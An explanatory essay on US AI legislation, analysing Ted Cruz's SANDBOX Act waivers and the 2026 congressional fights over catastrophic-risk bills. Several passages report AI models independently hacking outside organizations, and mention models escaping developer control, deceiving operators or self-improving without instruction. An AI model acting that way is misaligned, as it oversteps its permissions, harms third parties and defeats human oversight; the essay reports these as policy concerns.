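The company could therefore get its waiver in about eight months, even against the agency's advice. The agency would have to explain its objection in writing, including how likely the harm is and why a partial waiver would not work. It could also recommend a safeguard, such as a remote shutoff. The company would then have 60 days to revise its application, and the agency would have up to 60 more to review the revision.

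If the agency missed its deadline on day 104, the director would presume that it did not object and could proceed. The waiver still would not take effect until the company signed an agreement with both the director and the agency head. The bill does not specify what happens if the agency head refuses to sign.

The waiver would last two years and could be renewed for two more years up to four times, for a maximum of ten years. The agency would have no vote on renewals, which the director would have to grant unless circumstances had materially changed or the company had broken its agreement and failed to correct the problem.

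During the waiver, the government could not prosecute or fine the company for breaking the waived rule, as long as the company kept to its agreement. Consumers would keep any existing right to sue for actual damages or a court order, and every other law would still apply.

Suppose that on day 60 of the waiver the plant leaks gas and makes its neighbors ill. The company must report within 72 hours any incident that harms the health and safety of "a consumer," but the neighbors may not count as consumers. The company must also describe "any adverse incident" in its periodic reports, but the first is due on day 40, before the leak, and the next is due on day 395, about 30 days after the halfway mark. Unless the written agreement required more, OSTP might not hear of the leak from the company for eleven months.

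Even then, the director would have trouble ending the waiver early. The bill allows revocation when a company breaks its agreement and does not fix the problem within 30 days, or within a longer period if the director agrees. It does not mention revoking a waiver for a product that turns out to be more dangerous than expected.

Each year the director would report to Congress on the waivers granted and any harm to the public. A separate "special message" each May would recommend that Congress amend or repeal certain rules, on the grounds that companies had operated safely without them. Kraus explains that Congress could then act by simple majorities in both chambers, with no filibuster. The program would end 12 years after the director established it.

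### What the bill would do about catastrophic risk

The bill would have little immediate effect on catastrophic risk, because there are few relevant rules to waive. In September 2025 no federal rule required a company to test a frontier model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. President Trump had revoked Biden's executive order in his first week back in office. Business groups mostly want other kinds of rules relaxed. Kraus's examples include transportation rules that assume a human driver and 2011 guidance on how banks manage the risks of quantitative models.

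Some existing rules do guard against disasters, such as the federal rules on who may handle dangerous pathogens and how nuclear plants operate. The bill does not exclude these rules from its waivers, so a laboratory that used AI in its experiments could ask for one. The agency would presumably refuse, and the statutes behind the rules would still apply. But the final decision would be made by a White House office that has much less expertise in pathogens or reactors than the agency does.

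The bill's definitions would also do a poor job of identifying dangerous frontier models. If a model had a 1 in 1,000 chance of helping someone start a pandemic that killed ten million people, the expected toll would be 10,000 deaths, but few lawyers would say that the model was "likely to cause" them. An applicant might still have to describe the danger, because the bill requires applications to cover all reasonably foreseeable risks. But the agency would weigh the benefits against only the three defined kinds of risk.

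A more basic problem is that the company only has to describe the risks of waiving a particular rule. If a developer asked for relief from a lending rule, its model's ability to design a pathogen would be the same with or without the waiver, so the reviewing agency would have no reason to look for that ability. The 72-hour reporting duty also would not cover a near miss, such as a model that escaped its developer's control but hurt nobody.

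The bill could matter much more if Congress later ordered an agency to write safety rules for frontier models. Companies could then apply for waivers from those rules, and the director of OSTP could grant them over the agency's objection. Congress could prevent this by writing the requirements into the statute itself or by exempting the rules from the sandbox. The bill would not allow waivers of state laws such as California's SB 53.

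Cruz discussed AI risk at Axios and Politico conferences a week after introducing the bill. The Senate Commerce Committee published his remarks under the headline "We Must Do Both," referring to accelerating AI and managing its risks. As an example of managing risk, he cited the Take It Down Act, which he called "the only law in modern times regulating AI." He said fake intimate images had increased by more than 3,000 percent in a year and that more than 95 percent of the victims were women or teenage girls. He also promoted a bill to keep children under 13 off social media.

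These harms are serious but not catastrophic, and Cruz offered no comparable law for catastrophic ones. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) reported that he argued for putting beating China ahead of regulating AI safety, which is hard to describe as doing both.

Cruz was aware of the larger danger. GovTech reported that he asked Elon Musk how likely machines were to take over the world, as in the *Terminator* films, and Musk answered "20 percent likely, maybe 10 percent" within ten years. If Cruz thought the true figure was even a hundredth of that, a framework for AI law should address the risk.

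### The case for the sandbox

Supporters have a good argument, which has little to do with catastrophe, that agencies write rules for the technology of their day and seldom update them. R Street Institute's *The Cruz AI Policy Framework & SANDBOX Act* cites a 2017 Deloitte survey in which 68 percent of federal regulations had never been updated and another 17 percent only once. A sandbox would let regulators try a change on a small scale before making it permanent.

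At the September hearing, OSTP director Michael Kratsios gave the example of a pilot program in Trump's first term that exempted some drone operators from existing limits. He said the program's data allowed the Federal Aviation Administration to propose a rule for drones flying beyond their operators' sight.

The Deloitte figures are weaker evidence than they look, since a rule may go unchanged because it still works. The drone example is better evidence, but it led to a new rule suited to the technology. Kraus objects that Cruz's bill does nothing to favor modifying rules over abolishing them, although self-driving cars, for instance, arguably need new standards rather than none.

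A trial is also much better at revealing common problems than rare ones. Suppose a rule prevents an accident that would happen about once in 50 years without it. If the rule were waived, a two-year trial would have a 96 percent chance of passing without the accident, and even a ten-year trial would have an 82 percent chance. The director could then tell Congress that the company had operated safely without the rule. This is a serious flaw if the accident is large.

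The U.S. Chamber of Commerce also praised the bill. In the Senate Commerce Committee's *Industry Leaders, Policy Experts Back Chairman Cruz’s AI Policy Framework*, it said sandboxes could help shape a national framework that encourages innovation while "responsibly addressing nefarious uses of AI." The Chamber had separately asked OSTP to relax the requirement that lenders explain credit denials, because some AI models are hard to interpret. The bill would have limited effect on that requirement, because waiving the agency's rule would leave in force the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, which itself entitles applicants to reasons.

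Meta endorsed the bill's "broad scope" in the same collection of statements. If Cruz applied his capture argument here, he would ask what Meta expects to gain. Startups could also apply for waivers, but a large company can afford to file many more applications.

### The case against it

Public Citizen's *SANDBOX Act Puts Public Safety on the Chopping Block* argues that companies "could get hall passes from the very rules designed to protect the public." The consumer group says the bill would grant waivers automatically when an agency missed its deadline. This slightly overstates the provision, because the director "may proceed" but does not have to. The group also cites record company valuations as evidence that regulation is not holding AI back, but the value of the largest companies is weak evidence about whether an old rule is keeping a useful diagnostic tool out of a hospital.

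Cruz told such critics that a sandbox "is not a free pass." He told the subcommittee, "Conduct that is illegal without AI will remain illegal with AI." This is mostly right for statutes and private lawsuits, but nearly the opposite is true for waived rules. In the chemical plant example, the company could leave its plant without an operator because it used AI, while a competitor that did so without AI would face a fine.

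In December 2025 the Coalition for Sensible Safeguards (2025), an alliance of more than 220 labor, consumer and environmental groups, called the bill "a moratorium by another name." The comparison is poor, because the moratorium targeted state laws and the sandbox would not affect them. The coalition makes a better point when it objects that agencies would have to consult the private sector and technical experts, but not the people a waiver might endanger. Congress could easily require agencies to consult them too.

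The most damaging charge is that the White House could trade waivers for favors. Goodwin, in *The Rise of OIRA 2.0*, argues that using deregulation to hand out political favors is "prone to abuse." Belanger (2025), in *Ted Cruz AI bill could let firms bribe Trump*, reported that critics fear "sweetheart" deals between large technology companies and the administration. *Who gets to play in the AI sandbox?* (2025), in the conservative magazine American Thinker, also objects to giving one official with industry ties "unilateral, decision-making power" and argues for leaving sandboxes to the states.

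Supporters can reply that the bill makes such deals harder to hide. OSTP would have to publish its criteria for judging risk after taking public comments, and the director would have to explain in writing why an appeal succeeded. Congress would receive the name of every company with a waiver and its application materials. Nobody has yet received a waiver, so the abuse the critics describe is still hypothetical.

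The temptation would be considerable, however, because a waiver could be worth a great deal to a company whose competitors still had to follow the rule, and the official with the final say would work for the president. At the hearing, Maria Cantwell asked Kratsios whether an AI czar would be "waving a wand every day saying no and yes." He replied, "No, no, that sits with the agencies." Under Cruz's bill, the agencies would decide first, but Kratsios would decide any appeal. He could also apply for a waiver himself and overrule the agency if it refused.

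The courts might be a weak check. The bill lists several decisions that a court may review as final agency action, including an agency's refusal and the renewal of a waiver. The director's decision to overrule an agency is not on the list, so a challenger might first have to argue that a court can hear the case.

Congress could reduce the danger by leaving the final decision with the agencies, or by opening every waiver to all companies in the same position. The bill already opens waivers that the director proposes in this way, but not those that companies request. Lisa Blunt Rochester, a Democrat from Delaware, which had just launched its own AI sandbox, said at the hearing that she was not sure OSTP was the right place for a federal one.

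The bill has made little formal progress, even though Cruz chairs the committee responsible for it. As of June 2026, AIP's *Strengthening Artificial intelligence Normalization and Diffusion By Oversight and eXperimentation (SANDBOX) Act* listed no action beyond the bill's introduction and no cosponsors from either party. Opponents still took the bill seriously enough to publish a new report in September 2026, the Center for American Progress' *The SANDBOX Act Uses AI Policy as a Trojan Horse*. The bill will expire unless Congress passes it before the session ends in early January 2027, and Cruz would then have to introduce it again.

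## Members who dismissed extinction warnings, and the Senate dispute of autumn 2026

Other members of Congress, not all of them Republicans, shared Cruz's skepticism. Most of the members now remembered as skeptics distrusted the people giving the warnings or disliked a particular bill, but few denied that AI could cause a catastrophe.

### Earlier skeptics

On 11 July 2024, three weeks before Cruz made his regulatory-capture argument, JD Vance, then a Republican senator from Ohio, spoke at a Commerce Committee hearing on AI and privacy. He said that the heads of large technology companies, which already had an advantage in AI, often came to Congress to describe terrible dangers and ask for quick regulation. He worried that rules written under that pressure would help those companies at the expense of consumers. He did not say the dangers were imaginary, and his worry would apply equally whether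 or not the warnings were true.

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican with a master's degree in AI, came closer to denying the danger. He used to tell audiences that the main risk was not an army of evil robots with red laser eyes, and that people should worry more about ordinary harms such as the loss of privacy. That is a fair criticism of films, but it doesn't address the risk that a model will help someone design a pathogen or attack a power grid, since neither requires a robot.

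The Democrats objected to SB 1047, the California bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in September 2024. If a model cost more than $100 million to train, the bill would have required its developer to write a safety plan, be able to shut the model down, and take reasonable care to prevent disasters. Zoe Lofgren, Ro Khanna and six other House Democrats from California wrote to Newsom in August 2024 asking him to veto it. They argued that methods for testing models were still immature, that the bill could hurt developers who share their models openly, and that it concentrated on hypothetical extreme risks while neglecting harms such as discrimination and deepfakes. Nancy Pelosi called the bill "well-intentioned but ill informed."

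The letter ranks extinction below present harms, which is a judgment about the danger as well as the bill. But its objection to immature tests weakens as the tests improve, so a member could sign the letter in 2024 and vote for mandatory testing in 2026 without changing any principle.

### The warnings of September 2026

By September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had both reported that their AI models independently hacked into outside organizations. Altman and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then said that AI development should slow, according to Prior's *Republican Lawmakers Question Big Tech's AI Doomsday Warnings* (2026). Jacob Coxon, an Anthropic researcher, said he resigned partly because the people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. On 14 September, AI-related stocks fell worldwide, as Rozen reported in *US senators weigh requiring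 AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026).

The break-ins weakened Cruz's 2024 argument that the dangers were theoretical, because software had now done serious things on its own that its makers did not want. They also gave regulators something to study, which Cruz could fairly say regulators had lacked two years earlier. But the break-ins were far short of a catastrophe, and they do not show that extinction is likely.

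President Trump called the threat a "hoax" and wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told the news channel MS NOW that they took the risks seriously, according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana spoke of "the Terminator risk," meaning that AI systems might become something like an independent species that no longer works for people. House Speaker Mike Johnson defended the president, saying Trump was denying only that everyone would be dead in ten years, and noted that the election was 49 days away.

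### The skeptics' replies

Fox News interviewed several House Republicans that week. *GOP lawmakers smell something else behind Big Tech's AI doomsday warnings* (Elkind, 2026) described the party as divided over regulation, and Prior repeats what four of the doubters told the channel. The four made quite different arguments, and only Troy Downing of Montana clearly disputed the warnings themselves.

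Downing is a former research scientist at New York University's Courant Institute and founded an online calendar company. "I think there's a false sense of urgency," he said, adding that "the hyperbole is misplaced right now." Prior does not report that he gave a technical reason. Downing pointed instead to the executives' behavior, saying that any of them could halt the work at their own company, so "there's something else going on there."

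The usual reply is that a company that stops alone will be overtaken. If one of three equally advanced companies stops, its customers and researchers can move to the other two, so the danger may hardly fall while the company that stopped bears nearly all the losses. An executive who sincerely feared a catastrophe could therefore keep going and still want a law that bound all three. For the same reason, factory owners can support a pollution limit without being the first to pay for filters.

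This reply explains how the executives could behave this way and still be sincere, but it doesn't prove that they are. "If we don't build it, someone worse will" is a convenient belief for anyone who makes money by building it. Downing could ask for something less demanding than a unilateral halt, such as a public promise to stop if named competitors also stop. An executive who refused even that would be hard to believe. Downing's argument also doesn't work against Coxon, who stopped his own work even though he could not stop Anthropic's.

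Johnson made a similar point to Downing's at a press conference on 15 September. According to Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), he said that companies "can self-police" and should slow down if they want to, but that America would lose its edge over China under a moratorium. These claims are hard to reconcile, because if every leading American company slowed down voluntarily, the country would lose as much of its lead as if Congress had ordered them to. Johnson can avoid this conflict by assuming that only one or two companies would slow down, but then self-policing would do little about the danger.

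Brad Knott of North Carolina, a former federal prosecutor, was more concerned with competition. He said he distrusted large businesses that want to use "big government to suppress competition," and compared the AI companies to Google, Yahoo, Microsoft and Apple calling for sweeping regulation of all technology. Cruz agreed, telling Raw Story for *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) that the warnings included "an awful lot of what appeared to be rent-seeking by giant companies," meaning attempts to profit from government favors. Senator Rick Scott of Florida said that when he was governor, people who asked him to regulate their industry wanted to get rid of competitors.

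Scott's experience is evidence of how companies behave. But the fall in AI stocks is an odd result for a sales campaign, though a company might accept a bad week in exchange for a protected market later.

Knott also argued that "to protect AI for good, there has to be more than one option." Competition protects customers from high prices and keeps one company from gaining too much power, but it does not make accidents less likely. If each developer had an independent 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe in a given year, the total risk would be 1 percent with one developer and about 4.9 percent with five (1 − 0.99⁵). Knott's concern is a good reason to exempt small companies from expensive duties, but not the largest ones.

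The other two members doubted Congress more than the warnings. Ralph Norman of South Carolina, asked whether Congress should act before the end of the year, said, "It's too complex a subject. You've got to understand it." He had also told MS NOW that he did not see the concerns as a hoax, so he is better described as wanting delay. Cruz had said much the same about Congress's ignorance three years earlier. This argument gets weaker each time members repeat it without saying what they are doing to learn, because the models keep improving.

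Jimmy Patronis of Florida predicted that AI would cure cancer but said "it does need to have some oversight. It needs a kill switch." He thought Congress lacked the expertise to direct an emerging technology and suggested repealing Section 230, the law that shields technology companies from liability for what users post. Repeal would do little about a model that breaks into a computer network, since that harm doesn't come from a user's post. A kill switch is more relevant, and Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, had a bill to require one and to let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns. But somebody would have to decide whether a given switch works, including on a model that has copied itself elsewhere. Congress usually gives such decisions to an agency with engineers, as it does for aircraft.

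Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina told Raw Story that American companies did not need to slow down, because China wasn't doing so. He said someone did need to "make sure" the companies were "focusing their engineering effort on safety," but did not say who.

Obernolte, who had joked about laser eyes, now told reporters that "the sooner we can act, the better." He called the recent incidents "warning shots" and feared "a Chernobyl moment." His bill with Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, would require large developers to publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risk, and would preempt state laws on AI development for three years. He interpreted Trump's "hoax" remark as being about the dangers of excessive regulation, and said he agreed with Trump about those dangers.

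Obernolte's position changed less than it seems, because an AI agent that breaks into a company's network is much closer to the practical harms he used to stress than to a robot uprising. Norman took uncertainty as a reason to understand the subject before legislating, but Obernolte thought that if Congress waited, it might learn about the subject from a disaster.

### Cruz's talks with Thune and Klobuchar

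While Cruz complained about rent-seeking, he was negotiating a bill on catastrophic risk with John Thune, by then the Senate majority leader, and Amy Klobuchar. The Commerce Committee had approved an earlier AI bill from Thune and Klobuchar in 2024. On 10 September, *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that senators might introduce the new bill as early as the following week.

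The senators did not release a text, but Rozen learned the main provisions from a Senate aide and lobbyists. Developers would have a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable steps to prevent harm. The commerce secretary could ask a developer to prove it was taking such steps, and could send government auditors to test its products. The federal courts would have a role if the government wanted to block the release of a model it considered unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision there. States would lose the power to enforce their own laws on certain AI risks. The negotiators were still discussing how much power the government would have, and Rozen could not determine what would count as "reasonable."

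Cruz had moved a long way, at least in what he was willing to discuss. SB 1047, which he cited at a May 2025 hearing as an example of heavy-handed regulation, also rested on a duty of reasonable care. A power to block a model before release is also close to the prior approval he attacked at that hearing. But under the system Rozen describes, a company could apparently release its model unless the government intervened, whereas a licensing system would make it wait for approval.

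That difference matters most when the evidence is unclear. Suppose auditors think a model has a 2 percent chance of helping someone cause mass deaths but cannot prove it. A licensing agency could withhold approval. An agency that had to justify a block in court might lose or decide not to try. Cruz would see the need to go to court as protection against timid officials who forbid too much, and it is, but it also makes the government less able to act on a small chance of enormous harm.

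The lobbying also did not fit Cruz's theory of regulatory capture very well. *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (Gold and Wu, 2026) reports that OpenAI was the most supportive of the Commerce Committee talks. If a large company's support for a rule is a sign of rent-seeking, Cruz had to suspect his own bill; otherwise, he needed another reason to dismiss the companies' warnings.

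The talks did not produce a bill before the election. On 15 September Cruz said his committee was "working hard" on a possible markup but asked, "do we get bipartisan agreement?" John Barrasso, the second-ranking Senate Republican, did not expect anything to reach a vote. Maria Cantwell, the committee's senior Democrat, had given feedback but was not part of the negotiations. She opposed preempting state laws if the federal standard was too weak.

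By 29 September the talks had stalled, Everett and Gold reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (2026). Cruz told them that without an agreement "any markup would have to be during a lame duck," the weeks between the election and the start of the new Congress. "I'm frustrated by that," he said.

### The Warner bill

Later the same day, Senator Mark Warner, a Virginia Democrat, asked the Senate to pass a stricter bill by unanimous consent, a procedure that passes a bill without a vote unless a senator objects. Brian Schatz had co-sponsored the bill, and Andy Kim of New Jersey spoke for it. Cruz blocked it by objecting.

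Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) describes the main provisions. An AI Safety Board inside the Commerce Department would set enforceable technical standards and security controls. Developers of frontier models would have to adopt safety plans and give the board access to each new model at least 45 days before release. They would also have to report safety or security incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if an incident posed an imminent threat to national security.

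For a model due out on 1 December, the board would need access by 17 October. This need not delay the release by 45 days, because the board could test the model while the company did. The rule would be much more disruptive if every weekly update counted as a new model, so a workable law would need to define "new model" sensibly. The company would have to give the board access but would not need its approval, although a board with enforceable standards could in practice keep a model off the market by writing them strictly.

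Cruz said he shared the concerns about safety and was still working on his own bill. He objected that Warner's bill gave too much authority to the board and the Commerce Department, and said he preferred a role for "independent judges." He also wanted any federal standard to deal with the patchwork of state laws, and he described AI as an economic and ideological race with China. He said Congress must not legislate "hastily or in a closed manner."

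The last objection is a good one, because Warner was asking the Senate to create a new regulator without a roll call, using a bill that did not yet have a number. But Cruz, as chairman, was best placed to give the bill a hearing and a markup. His own negotiations were also fairly closed, since the public had not seen a text and the senior Democrat on his committee was not taking part.

His preference for judges is more debatable. Federal judges serve for life, so a president cannot easily use them to punish a company he dislikes, and they regularly decide technical disputes with the help of expert witnesses. But they are slow unless someone asks for an emergency order, and they would depend on the government's tests for most of their evidence. A court could review the board's decisions without replacing the board.

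Cruz was much less worried about unchecked officials when he wrote the SANDBOX Act, which would let the White House waive a rule over an agency's objection. He wanted judges to review officials' restrictions on companies but made no clear provision for them to review exemptions. Someone who thinks overregulation is the main danger might accept that difference, but it is harder to defend if a mistaken exemption could kill a great many people.

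Warner said his request was already "as pared down as possible" and that he had not talked to a member of either party who didn't think Congress needed to act. He feared that if Congress did not get safety right, its work on jobs, liability and national security might come to nothing. Schatz asked whether companies heading for enormous stock offerings would voluntarily regulate themselves at the expense of their share price. Vance and Cruz had used the same suspicion of corporate motives to argue against regulation. Schatz's version is at least as plausible, because a company has to persuade Congress to pass a rule it would profit from but only has to wait if it profits from having none.

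On the same day, Trump and technology executives signed a voluntary "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities," which makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely. Not all Republican senators thought that was enough. In an op-ed that day, Josh Hawley of Missouri called for mandatory testing before release. He and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal already had a bill to create a testing program in the Energy Department.

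### Cantwell's framework and the midterm elections

Cantwell published her own plan on 7 October, which Roll Call described in *Sen. Maria Cantwell looks to federal testing role in AI safety framework* (2026). NIST would set standards for frontier models, and these would cover catastrophic risks such as loss of control. The government and outside groups would test the models continuously, and independent auditors would check that developers met the standards. Developers would have to disclose risks publicly and report serious incidents, including "unsafe recursive self-improvement," in which a model develops itself or other models without human instruction.

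An aide said national security experts would be suited to checking whether a model could design a biological weapon, while an outside tester might be able to check whether agents deceive their operators or escape from a test environment. Continuous testing partly addresses the R Street Institute's old complaint that an audit is obsolete before it is finished, but it would cost more than a single test. The framework leaves penalties to be decided later.

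Cantwell's position had also changed. Earlier in 2026 she co-sponsored a bill by the Republican Todd Young directing NIST's AI center to develop voluntary testing standards. Her new plan would make such standards compulsory for the models they cover. Cruz can claim to have predicted this, since he warned of it when he attacked voluntary standards in 2024. Cantwell's supporters can answer that a series of dangerous incidents prompted the change, not bureaucratic ambition.

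In November the Democrats won control of the Senate, which will end Cruz's chairmanship in January 2027. Cantwell is his likely successor. By 20 November Senate Democrats were debating how to set AI rules quickly in the next Congress, and one senator had proposed a select committee, according to the Associated Press's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* (2026). It could give AI more attention, but it might also compete with the Commerce Committee for control of the legislation.

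The result gave Cruz a stronger reason to settle in the lame-duck session, because he wanted preemption and would soon lose control of the committee's agenda. It also gave Democrats a reason to wait for better terms. By early December, the session had produced no law on frontier AI.

Waiting is also risky for the Democrats. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome a filibuster, so the new majority will still need Republicans, and Trump suggested in September that he would not sign new rules for AI. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of both chambers. Cruz will no longer decide what the committee votes on, but he can still object whenever a senator asks for unanimous consent.
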